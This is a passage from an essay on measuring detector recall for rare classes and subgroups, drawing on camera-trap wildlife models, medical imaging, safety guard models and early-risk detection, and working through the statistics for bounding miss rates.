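Estimates for individual species were less robust. In the experts' labels, nilgai, a large antelope, used more sites outside Nepal's Bardia National Park than inside it, but none of the models reproduced this result. Nilgai had only 185 training images, among the fewest of any species. In Kenya, the models appeared to confuse Grant's gazelle, which had 543 training images, with the similar Thomson's gazelle, which had 5,580. Grey langurs had only 391 images, but the models consistently reproduced the pattern in the experts' labels, perhaps because monkeys look so different from deer.

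A correct conclusion could also be an accident. Sambar deer used more sites inside the park, and the standard model missed this. Some models trained on much worse data found it, but Bevan and colleagues think this was because they mislabelled other animals as sambar.

Bevan and colleagues discarded every label with a confidence below 70%, which is common practice. Bad training labels lowered the models' confidence, so more labels fell below the cut-off, and some rarer species disappeared from the results. The comparison of daily activity patterns then left out any species with fewer than 20 detections. The team acknowledges that its accuracy measure doesn't count missing species, so the worst failures did not lower the average. A safety team would make the same mistake if it averaged results only over the categories in which its detector had raised enough flags.

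The test images came from the same cameras as the training images, and the analysis included only species with at least 20 expert labels in the test set. Errors would probably be larger at new sites or for even rarer species.

In *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) had been more hopeful, arguing that ecologists can use a model's labels without a person checking each one, provided they first validate the model for the question they want to answer. At 227 new camera locations in Gabon, the number of species per camera based on the model's labels closely matched the experts' count. Estimates of where leopards, golden cats and elephants live also matched, at least after the team discarded uncertain labels.

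With a 90% confidence cut-off, the model's labels explained only about 10% of the variation in the experts' estimates for chimpanzees, compared with 91% for leopards. Chimpanzee recall had seemed good, at 88.4% with a 70% cut-off. Results for other animals at that cut-off varied widely.

| Animal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Forest elephant | 91.9% | 98.4% |
| Leopard | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Chimpanzee | 83.5% | 88.4% |
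| Mandrills and drills | 83.9% | 29.0% |
| Crested guineafowl | 100% | 5.3% |
| Nkulengu rail | 0% | 0% |

Every bird the model labelled a crested guineafowl was one, so checking those labels would have found no errors, even though the model missed almost all the crested guineafowl. The recall figures also appear to leave out the pictures whose labels the team discarded, about a quarter of the total. If the team discarded the labels of a quarter of the chimpanzee pictures, the model would have correctly labelled only about 66% of all chimpanzee pictures.

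The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that species counts were largely reliable but that results for particular species had serious errors. Whytock and colleagues' case for skipping human checks is based on four species that the survey was designed to study, and it failed for one of them. It gives little support for skipping the checks on a species whose results nobody has validated.

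### A general-purpose model in Colombia

*Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) examined whether general-purpose AI models avoid the long-tail problem by training on so much material. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of vertebrates that live in Colombia, with 2,000 each of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fishes. The idea came from a mistake ChatGPT made with a Colombian camera-trap picture of a small mammal. It identified the animal as a relative of the ringtail that isn't known to live in the country, but an expert recognised it as an opossum.

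GPT-5.2 named the exact species in 9.5% of the photographs. It did better on species with more photographs on iNaturalist. For mammals, the odds of a correct answer about tripled with each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of iNaturalist photographs. The model was less accurate on recently described mammals and reptiles than on long-known ones. Claude and Gemini models showed similar patterns.

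Paez Salamanca also fitted curves to estimate accuracy for poorly photographed species, those at the 10th percentile of photo availability. The estimates were 6% to 12% for birds, reptiles, amphibians and fishes, and 41% for mammals. The raw results are a safer guide, because the mammal estimate is hard to reconcile with them. GPT-5.2 was right on only 17.2% of all the mammal photographs, and it should not have been right more often on the species with the fewest pictures. The curves give more weight to answers that the model marked as confident, but this could raise the mammal average only to about 23%, even if every confident answer was correct.

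The test was harsher than normal use in one way, because the prompt told the model to name a species even when it was unsure. Letting it answer "unknown" might have reduced false identifications, but it would not have found more rare species. The pictures were people's photographs from iNaturalist, which are often clearer than camera-trap images. The sample gave rare and common groups similar weight, so 9.5% is not the accuracy to expect on an ordinary day's pictures. The study supports the narrower claim that a very large general model can still have a long tail of species it identifies poorly.

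### Recall for each category of harm

Overall recall can hide a missed category just as it can hide a weak site. Here is an invented example.

| Category | True cases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Harassment | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Self-harm | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Poisons | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 926 | 93% |

Catching all ten poison cases would raise overall recall by one percentage point, but so would catching ten more cases of fraud. A team trying to improve the total therefore has no more reason to work on poisons than on fraud. Averaging the four categories equally gives 69%, which signals a problem, but only the separate rows show which category is failing. Ten cases are too few to establish that the true recall on poisons is zero, though they are enough to rule out 90%.

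Developers of guard models seldom publish recall by category. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports it for three guards on 1,440 Arabic chatbot answers, 120 in each of 12 categories. Two people labelled each answer and a third settled disagreements. The table shows five of the categories, and its last column gives the accuracy of a "guard" that calls every answer safe.

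| Category | Unsafe answers | Qwen3Guard recall | Llama Guard 4 recall | Llama Guard 4 accuracy | Accuracy of "always safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 60 | 83.3% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| Non-violent crimes | 58 | 91.4% | 19.0% | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Sex-related crimes | 33 | 100% | 12.1% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 33 | 87.9% | 39.4% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 63 | 87.3% | 33.3% | 65.0% | 47.5% |

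Llama Guard 4 had lower recall on sex-related crimes than on violent crimes. Its accuracy was higher only because fewer of the answers about sex-related crimes were unsafe. The third guard, PolyGuard, caught 6.7% of all the unsafe answers. Combining the three by majority vote did not fix the low recall, because the two weaker guards could outvote Qwen3Guard. The vote caught 28.3% of the unsafe answers about violent crimes.

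Qwen3Guard had high recall but raised many false alarms. On sex-related crimes, it caught all 33 unsafe answers, but its accuracy of 77.5% implies that it also flagged 27 of the 87 safe ones.

The way the researchers chose the answers probably makes recall look too high. About half were answers that at least one guard had flagged, and the rest were answers that none had flagged. If the guards together flagged 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and 800 of the flagged answers and 200 of the unflagged ones were unsafe, they would have caught 80% of the unsafe answers. But a sample of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers would contain about 400 unsafe answers that they caught and about 11 that they missed, so recall would appear to be 97%.

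The guards may also rank differently on other tests. In the *BabelSafe* results described earlier, PolyGuard caught far more harmful answers than a Qwen3Guard model did. Guards can also differ widely on specialised subjects. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%. The study suggests that the service's training data had too few disguised medical requests.

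A detector can do badly on a category because of how the category is defined, even when examples aren't rare. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared five models of very different sizes on seven categories. The F1 of the largest, Llama Guard 3 8B, ranged from 0.384 to 0.775, and all five models did badly on the same three categories. The study attributes this to how the categories were defined. A team should therefore check whether its reviewers agree on a weak category before it pays for more examples.

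### Made-up positives

When real cases are scarce, a team can create artificial ones. In *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*, Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues cut animals out of photographs from the Serengeti and pasted them onto empty backgrounds. They trained models on 500 real pictures per species, with or without 500 of these artificial ones, and tested the models at new locations.

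The artificial pictures raised mean average precision by only 0.016, a relative gain of 8%, give or take 2%. Their empty backgrounds came from the test locations. A biologist could paste animals onto a new camera's first empty pictures in the same way, but the result doesn't show that using backgrounds from elsewhere would help at a location with no pictures.

Eight species (17%) did substantially worse. Seven of them are at least partly active at night or dusk, and the researchers had not matched the time of day, so some night-time animals may have ended up in daytime scenes. Species with more cut-outs scored higher, so the method can help most where there are already enough varied pictures to copy from. In a separate experiment, artificial pictures helped when there were one or two real pictures per species and hurt when there were four or eight.

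Safety teams can ask a language model to write harmful requests, which gives them more variety than cutting and pasting. But *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard trained on generated text, warns that a broad instruction tends to produce a few typical cases. The guard's developers divided each harm into many subcategories and generated a set number of examples for each. This spreads the examples out, but the generator still won't cover a kind of harm that nobody listed.

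The choice of harmless training examples also matters. Karne trained one guard whose only harmless examples were safe requests containing an alarming word, such as a question about killing a computer process. With no ordinary text in training, the guard gave 7% to 11% of everyday prompts a score close to 1. Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995 to limit the false alarms, and recall fell to 40% on the guard's own test and 18% on outside data. Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training set largely fixed the problem.

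Generated cases are riskier in a test than in training, because they may be easier than real ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of typical requests about poisons and 30% of unusual ones. If 40% of real requests are unusual, its recall on real requests is 69%. If only 5% of the generated requests are unusual, its recall on generated requests is about 92%. The result will be even more misleading if the same generator wrote the training examples, since the detector may have learned to recognise that generator's style. The test can also understate recall if the team asks for deliberately difficult cases that real users seldom write.

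A team can check whether generated cases are easier to catch than real ones by comparing the two in a category where it has plenty of real cases. If the detector misses 5% of real fraud but only 1% of generated fraud, the generated test understates the miss rate by a factor of five. The factor may be different for poisons, so the team shouldn't use it to correct the poison figure. Results on generated cases should have their own column in the table. If the detector catches 450 of 500 generated poison requests and 0 of 10 real ones, the team should report the two results side by side rather than combine them into a catch rate of 88%.

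## Testing on juveniles and early forms of a harm

A detector can do well on a common class and still miss one form of it. A red deer calf is smaller than an adult and has no antlers, but many projects label both as "red deer". Suppose 95% of the deer pictures show adults and 5% show calves. A model that finds 96% of the adults and 20% of the calves has a recall of 92% on red deer. Results broken down by species would show poor recall on a rare species, but not on the calves, because they share a label with the adults.

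### Young deer and a confidence filter

Chemery, Edelhoff and Bothmann (2026), in *Beyond Off-the-Shelf Models*, built a tool that helps ecologists train their own classifiers, and tried it on red deer from a forest in Bavaria. Biologists had labelled the deer by age and sex. By default, the tool discards every box with a MegaDetector confidence below 0.96, because such boxes may be empty or show only part of an animal.

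| Age | Labelled boxes | Boxes kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,946 | 573 | 19% |
| Yearling | 420 | 92 | 22% |
| Juvenile | 517 | 59 | 11% |

Filtering reduced the number of juveniles per 100 adults from 17.5 to 10.3. A biologist who used the filtered pictures to judge how well the herd was breeding would get a figure about 40% lower, even with a perfect age classifier. Chemery and colleagues call the mix of ages before and after filtering "approximately equivalent", and the share of adults changed little, from 74% to 78%. They don't explain the loss of juveniles. Juveniles are small and may stand partly hidden behind their mothers, and either could lower the detector's confidence.

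### What the age classifier's scores imply

Over 24 runs, the age classifier had an accuracy of 90.68%, a precision of 82.22% and an F1 of 86.24%. A model that labelled every deer an adult would get almost exactly the same scores. Precision and F1 are averaged over the age classes, weighted by the number of test deer in each class, and a class that the model never predicts scores zero.

To see why, let *p* be the share of adults among the tested deer, and suppose the model always answers "adult". It is right only about the adults, so its accuracy is *p*. For the adult class, precision is *p* and recall is 1, so F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Every other class scores zero, so each weighted average is the adult score multiplied by *p*.

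| Measure | Formula | Result if *p* = 0.9068 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *p* | 90.68% | 90.68% |
| Weighted precision | *p*² | 82.23% | 82.22% |
| Weighted F1 | 2*p*² / (1 + *p*) | 86.25% | 86.24% |

The differences of 0.01 points are rounding. If 1,877 of 2,070 deer were adults, all three results would match the published figures exactly.

This is a calculation from the published figures, not a finding of the study. Recall for each age class would confirm or refute it, but the paper doesn't report that. The sex classifier does not show the same pattern. If it had always predicted the same sex, its accuracy of 92.53% would imply a weighted precision of 85.6%, but the published weighted precision is 92.79%.

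Adults made up only 78% of the deer that passed the filter, so *p* = 0.91 needs an explanation. The evaluation excluded every prediction with a confidence below 0.75, about 1,530 of 3,600. (The paper describes these numbers as averages across runs, but they fit the total for 24 test sets of 150 boxes each.) If the calculation is right, the filter removed most of the young deer, and the model classified the rest as adults. Each test set would have contained only about 12 juveniles before filtering.

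The task was also harder for the model than for the biologists, who often judged a deer's age by comparing it with others in the picture. The model was given cropped images, which left out those other deer.

A safety team can run this check on any detector by calculating the score for giving the same answer every time. If the detector marks a true case "uncertain", the team should also count that case as a miss unless someone will actually review it.

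### People misread young deer too

Newbolt and Ditchkoff asked 726 people to sort pictures of 96 deer into adult males, adult females and fawns (*Misidentification Error Associated With Classifications of White-tailed Deer Images*, 2019). Most of them had experience with trail cameras. The odds of a correct answer were 4.7 times as high for adult males as for adult females, and 11.5 times as high as for fawns. At those ratios, a viewer who got 95% of the adult males right would get about 80% of the adult females and 62% of the fawns right. The sample was small, so the ratio for fawns could be from about 4 to 31.

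Viewers usually mistook fawns for adult females. The fawns were six to eight months old, and many had lost their spots. Adult males were easier to identify because of their antlers, which were branched in 28 of the 32 pictures.

A follow-up survey, *Training and experience increase classification accuracy in white-tailed deer camera surveys* (Elliott, Newbolt and colleagues, 2022), used adult males with short, unbranched "spike" antlers for 21 of its 22 male pictures. This time, viewers did worse on adult males than on adult females, and mistook most of the misread males for fawns. Adult males had seemed easy to identify in the first test because it included so few with spike antlers.

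Elliott and colleagues also gave about half of the viewers a short guide, which explained that a deer with any hard antler is almost certainly an adult. Those viewers classified 80.5% of the deer correctly, compared with 73.4% for the others. Their odds of a correct answer were 6.4 times those of the other viewers for adult males, but only 1.35 times for fawns. Many people had evidently seen the spike antlers without knowing that they indicate an adult, which is easy to teach. The guide helped much less with telling a large fawn from a small female, which depends on body proportions.

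There is much less direct evidence on juveniles than on new sites or rare species. The software study is small and reports no recall by age, and both surveys tested people on deer from one enclosure in Alabama. Medical imaging provides better evidence that a good score for a class can hide poor performance on a subgroup.

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently.

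In one example, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type, which showed that the model had found 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses (roughly 4 of 12).

Another model detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the test cases already had one. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without one, who were untreated and whose lives were at risk.

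A harm detector could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company's known self-harm cases come mostly from conversations in which the chatbot gave the user a helpline number. A detector that reads the replies could learn to recognise the number. It would then have high recall on users who had already received the number and low recall on the others.

### Early stages of a harm

Many harms look different early on than they do later. A person planning an attack may first ask about a building's opening hours, and someone at risk of self-harm may first mention sleepless nights. Known harms can also take unusual forms, such as a fraud that starts with a message apparently sent to the wrong number. A test set built from reported cases may contain few early or unusual forms, because people tend to report a harm only once it is obvious.

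The comparison with young animals fails in one respect. A fawn is already a deer when the camera photographs it, but an abuser's friendly first message may contain nothing harmful, and most messages like it do not lead to abuse. Often only later events show that a conversation was at an early stage of harm.

Research on grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, shows how much labels matter. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. The abuser first exchanges personal information and builds trust, then introduces sexual topics, and finally presses for a meeting. Earlier researchers cut long grooming chats into pieces and trained their detectors with every piece labelled as grooming, even small talk. An and colleagues instead label each message and treat the whole first stage as harmless,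 because it resembles ordinary chat.

This should reduce false alarms, but it also means the test can't measure misses in the first stage, since an alert counts as correct only if it comes at a message from one of the two later stages. The test set is also weak because length alone could separate many of its 69 grooming chats, which average 2,050 messages, from its 11,733 ordinary ones, which average 36.

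The gaming platform Roblox tries to catch grooming earlier by looking at more than one message. Its older filters examined a single line or a few lines of text, its safety chief said in remarks that TechSpot reported. Its newer system, Sentinel, adds up weak signals across a user's recent messages, according to ROOST, a non-profit that shares open-source safety tools. Sentinel compares those messages with a set of harmless chats and a set of messages that Roblox removed for endangering children.

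Roblox (2025) says Sentinel helped its staff submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025. These reports are evidence that Sentinel finds real cases, but they don't show what share it misses. Its harmful examples also come from cases that moderators recognised, so an approach that moderators have never recognised may not resemble any of those examples.

### Scoring how early an alert comes

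Since 2017, a research competition called eRisk has tested how early software can detect signs of depression and other risks in people's online posts. In the current depression task, each system receives a Reddit user's discussions one at a time. After each one, it can wait for more or raise an alert, which is final.

The competition's best-known score is Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE), which Losada and Crestani introduced in 2016. It gives each user a penalty and averages the penalties, so lower is better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) lists the values from the first competition.

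| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed user | Delay cost, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Other user | 0.13 | 0 |

The 0.13 is the share of depressed people among the test users. For an alert after *k* posts, with a deadline of *o* posts,

delay cost = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*))

With *o* = 50, the penalty for an alert is almost 0 after 8 posts, 0.5 after 50, and almost 1 after 60, about the same as for a miss. The score therefore works nearly like a hard deadline and penalizes an alert after 40 posts hardly more than one after 8.

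ERDE is a poor guide to the miss rate. The table shows five of the entries reported in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025).

| Entry | Precision | Recall | Median posts before a correct alert | ERDE with *o* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, run 4 | 77% | 94% | 8 | 0.03 |
| ELiRF-UPV, run 2 | 83% | 47% | 8 | 0.07 |
| SINAI-UJA, run 1 | 17% | 100% | 2 | 0.07 |
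| Capy-team, run 1 | 11% | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |
| COTECMAR-UTB, run 1 | 25% | 1% | 1 | 0.11 |

Two entries scored 0.07, although one missed 53% of the depressed users and the other missed none. Capy-team's entry, which in effect flagged everyone, scored about the same as COTECMAR-UTB's, which flagged almost nobody. Only 102 of the 909 users were depressed, so the small penalty for a false alarm, multiplied by the 807 other users, came to about as much as the penalty for missing all 102.

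Parapar and colleagues acknowledge that ERDE is hard to interpret. They also report F1 multiplied by a speed factor that falls as the median delay grows. But they calculate the delay only for users the system caught, so the entry that caught 1% has a perfect speed of 1.00. Reporting recall and delay separately is more informative.

*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) reports a best F1 of 0.83 in 2026, with a median alert after 9 discussions. Chiu's own simplest entry caught all 20 depressed users in a validation set drawn from the 2025 data, but only 71% of those in the official 2026 test.

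One of Chiu's failed experiments resembles the deer filter. Keeping only the posts most similar to the symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire roughly doubled the ERDE on validation data, from 0.027 to 0.055. Chiu explains that some depressed people reveal their state through unremarkable posts, which the filter discarded. The filter also made people who wrote sympathetically about others' depression look depressed themselves.

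"Early" in eRisk means after few posts, which isn't necessarily early in the illness. The depressed users' histories cover more than four years on average, and the labels don't include when the depression began. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark for detecting cognitive decline, simulates its users and sets the onset of their decline, so it can count the days from onset to detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

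A safety team can come closer to testing a detector on early forms of a harm if reviewers mark where each stage begins in real cases. The team then runs the detector on each conversation up to each mark. In a hypothetical example, the team does this with 100 grooming conversations.

| Conversation up to | Flagged so far |
|---|---|
| The first request for secrecy | 12 |
| The first sexual message | 31 |
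| The first request to meet | 78 |
| The end | 95 |

Recall is 95% over whole conversations but 31% by the time of the first sexual message. If the purpose is to step in before that message, the miss rate is 69%. The team also needs the false-positive rate on harmless friendly conversations of similar length. Some of the 69 missed conversations may contain no usable evidence at that point. They still count as misses, but a better classifier reading the same text wouldn't catch them.

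### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups: listing them in advance, reading the model's errors, and grouping cases automatically. Each can miss subgroups that another would find, so a team should combine them.

1. **List the forms in advance.** Ask investigators and clinicians which stages and variants of the harm they know, and label each true case in the test set accordingly. If there are 1,000 true cases, this takes 1,000 labels, however much harmless traffic the test contains. The list can include only forms that somebody already knows about.
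2. **Count what each filter removes.** Do this separately for each form, as in the table of deer ages.
3. **Read the misses alongside some catches.** A radiologist noticed the chest-drain problem by looking through the model's errors. The catches are needed for comparison. If 60% of the missed grooming chats contain no sexual language, that matters if the figure for caught chats is 10%, but not if it is 58%.
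4. **Group similar cases automatically.** Have software cluster the true cases, then read the clusters with the lowest recall. Sorting by recorded details such as language is also worthwhile, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that important failures in medical imaging don't always follow the details that developers have on record.
5. **Check any suspect group on new cases.** Some groups will look bad by chance. If a detector's true recall is 90% everywhere and a team examines 20 separate groups of 10 cases, there is a 77% chance that at least one group will show a recall of 70% or less.

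Automatic grouping has a mixed record. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster, so anyone reading the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason. These methods usually cluster a model's internal features, but training makes the model discard variation that seems irrelevant to its task, and the subgroup may differ in that way. Clustering the features of a different model may avoid this.

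Once the team has confirmed a subgroup on new cases, it should give that subgroup its own column in the results table. All five steps start from true cases the team already has, so they can't reveal a form of harm that nobody has reported.

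## How many known cases a test needs

If a detector catches all ten of a team's known poison requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A team can run the same calculation in reverse to decide how many known cases to collect before a test.

### When the test finds no misses

Suppose a detector misses each case with probability *m*, and the test has *n* independent cases. The chance that the detector catches all of them is

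(1 − *m*)^*n*

If a given miss rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the number of cases needed:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*)

| To show that the miss rate is below | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The "95% confidence" of such a test describes how the method performs over many tests. If the true miss rate is 1% or more, at most 5% of tests with 299 cases will show no misses.

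Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, solve the same equation for *m*, to find what a small drug trial with no side effects can show:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This bound is close to 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *m*) is about −*m* when *m* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 1% for 300 cases, which is almost exact, and 30% for ten cases, where the exact bound is 26%. For a very rare harm, the number of cases in the test may depend on how many anyone has found. A team with only 40 can show at best that the miss rate is below about 7%.

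Here *n* counts only true cases. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) instead applied the rule of three to a random sample of 600 conversations with a mental-health chatbot, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of all conversations that are missed cases. If 1% of conversations involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, the safety system could miss half of those and still be within the bound.

### When the test finds some misses

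Many good detectors would fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases, although its miss rate is half the 1% limit. A larger test that allows a few misses is usually better.

The exact method for such a test is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For *x* misses in *n* cases, the upper bound is the value of *m* at which a result this good or better would have a 5% chance:

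Σ C(*n*, *i*) *m*^*i* (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *x*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*. With 2 misses in 300 cases, the observed miss rate is 0.7% and the upper bound is 2.1%. A two-sided interval instead allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and here it runs from 0.1% to 2.4%. A report should say whether it gives a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval.

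The same equation shows how many cases a team needs if it allows some misses.

| Misses found | Cases needed for a bound of 5% | Cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The team has to choose a row before the test. Suppose it runs 59 cases, finds one miss, and then adds 34 more cases to reach the next row. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the first test, but a 7.5% chance of passing either the first test or the extended one. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies these bounds to software that learns by trial and error, recommends adding cases only while a pass still looks possible. That can save a lot of work, but the calculation has to account for checking the results more than once.

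Comparing two detectors takes many more cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. The same calculation applies to a miss rate, although running both detectors on the same cases usually reduces the number needed.

### Cases that come in groups

All these numbers assume independent cases, which ten frames of one fox or ten messages from one fraudster are not.

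Counting related items separately makes a bound look tighter without adding much evidence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluations, reports a check that wrongly admitted none of 20 components, so the upper bound on its rate of wrongful admission is 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gives none of 54 and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper sensibly bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

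The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the results within a group are. At *ρ* = 0, two cases from one site are no more alike than any other two. At *ρ* = 1, the detector catches either all of a site's cases or none. With *k* cases in each group, the variance of the measured miss rate is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

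The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. For 300 cases in groups of 10 with *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 81. If the detector misses none of the cases, the upper bound on its miss rate therefore rises from 1% to about 3.6%.

Kaur points out that putting an effective sample size into the zero-miss formula is only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary from site to site. With the same *ρ* of 0.3, that model gives a bound of 2.3%. If about a tenth of the sites have a miss rate of 32% and the rest have no misses, *ρ* is still 0.3 but the bound is 3.1%. The approximation's 3.6% is higher than both, so it is cautious in these cases, but the correct bound depends on how the misses are spread across sites.

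Measured values of *ρ* vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found about 0.74 for variants of one maths question and about 0.04 for programming tasks from one code repository. In a clean test of 300 cases in groups of 10, the bound would be about 1.4% if *ρ* were 0.04 and about 7.4% if it were 0.74.

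None of these values comes from a safety classifier's misses, so a team needs to measure its own. A test with no misses can't provide one, because every case has the same result. Earlier tests of similar detectors are the obvious source.

### More sites or more cases per site

Adding cases at the same sites soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of sites divided by *ρ*. With 30 sites and *ρ* = 0.3, the limit is 100, however many cases each site supplies.

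| Test | Total cases | Effective sample size | Bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sites, 10 cases each | 300 | 81 | 3.6% |
| The same 30 sites, with 1,000 more cases | 1,300 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 10 more sites, with 10 cases each | 400 | 108 | 2.7% |

Here, a total of 100 cases from ten new sites are more useful than a thousand extra cases from the old sites, though the reverse would be true if *ρ* were close to zero.

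Qiu measured this effect on maths tests of 100 questions. When each question came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw of questions to the next. When the test used ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Going from five to ten variants per template would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

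### Resampling whole sites

The cluster bootstrap finds an interval without a formula for *ρ*. It works like this:

1. From a test with, say, 40 sites, draw 40 sites at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some sites will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every case from each site drawn and calculate the miss rate.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

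Because each site's cases stay together, the interval reflects how much the results differ between sites. Fergus used this method in the African comparison of DeepFaune-SSA and SpeciesNet, resampling 5,632 clusters. Each cluster was a camera site or, in one dataset without site names, a sequence of images.

The interval for DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy ran from 89.4% to 90.8%, about twice as wide as it would be for 27,678 independent images. SpeciesNet's ran from 50.3% to 55.7%, over four times as wide. An interval's width grows with the square root of the design effect, so the design effects were roughly 4 and 21. The same images gave about as much information as 7,000 independent ones for testing DeepFaune-SSA, but only about 1,300 for SpeciesNet, whose accuracy varied much more from place to place. A value of *ρ* measured on one detector may therefore be badly wrong for another.

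The method needs many sites. In Qiu's tests, the method's 95% intervals contained the right answer only 85% of the time with ten maths templates, and 53% of the time with two code repositories. Qiu proposes estimating *ρ* from other data, such as earlier results or a pilot with at least 15 sources, and using that estimate to widen the ordinary interval.

The bootstrap also fails when there are no errors, because every resample then has none either. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of language models that screen for biological hazards, reports a false-positive interval of 0.000 to 0.000 for three models. The models wrongly flagged none of 63, 82 and 100 harmless items, respectively. The zero-event formula gives upper bounds of 4.6%, 3.6% and 3.0%.

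### Dividing the cases among subgroups

The miss rate in a small subgroup can be well above the bound on the overall miss rate. Suppose 90% of true cases are in English and 10% in Swahili, and a test uses 300 independent cases in the same proportions. If the detector misses none, the bound is 1.1% for the 270 English cases and 9.5% for the 30 Swahili ones. With 150 cases in each language and no misses, the bound would be 2.0% for both.

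The equal split makes the overall miss rate less precise. The team has to weight English back to 90% to calculate it, and if the two languages have similar miss rates, the 300 cases give only about as much precision as 183 randomly sampled ones. An equal split is usually still a good choice for a rare-harm detector, but that depends on which claim matters most. A simple way to plan the test is to set the upper limit needed on the miss rate for each important subgroup, find how many cases each limit requires, and add them up. Twenty subgroups, each with a limit of 5%, need at least 1,180 cases in total.

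Without such a plan, a small class can go almost untested. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a recall of 99.4% on 311 malicious instructions. Its test set had only six items in a "suspicious" class, and the detector labelled one of them correctly. The paper gives an interval of 3% to 56% for that class and warns that the 99.4% figure does not measure performance on it.

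A detector tested on many subgroups can look good on one of them by luck, just as it can look bad. If it misses 5% of cases in each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup has 59 test cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one subgroup will show no misses. That result would wrongly suggest a miss rate below 5% for that subgroup.

If the team will release the detector only when every subgroup passes, each test can stay at 95% confidence, because a single bad subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if the tests allow no misses, even a good detector will almost never be released. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% in every subgroup has about a seven in a million chance of passing all 20 tests. The tests therefore need more known cases and should allow some misses.

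If the team will release the detector for whichever subgroups pass, each subgroup needs a stricter test. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of subgroups. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect deception by AI models, applied this correction when checking the labels in 29 families of examples, with another model as the judge. The aim was 95% confidence that no family had more than 5% of its labels wrong. Dividing the 5% chance of a false pass by 29 leaves 0.17% for each family, so a family with no errors needs 125 checked labels to pass instead of 59.

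### Using what the team already knows

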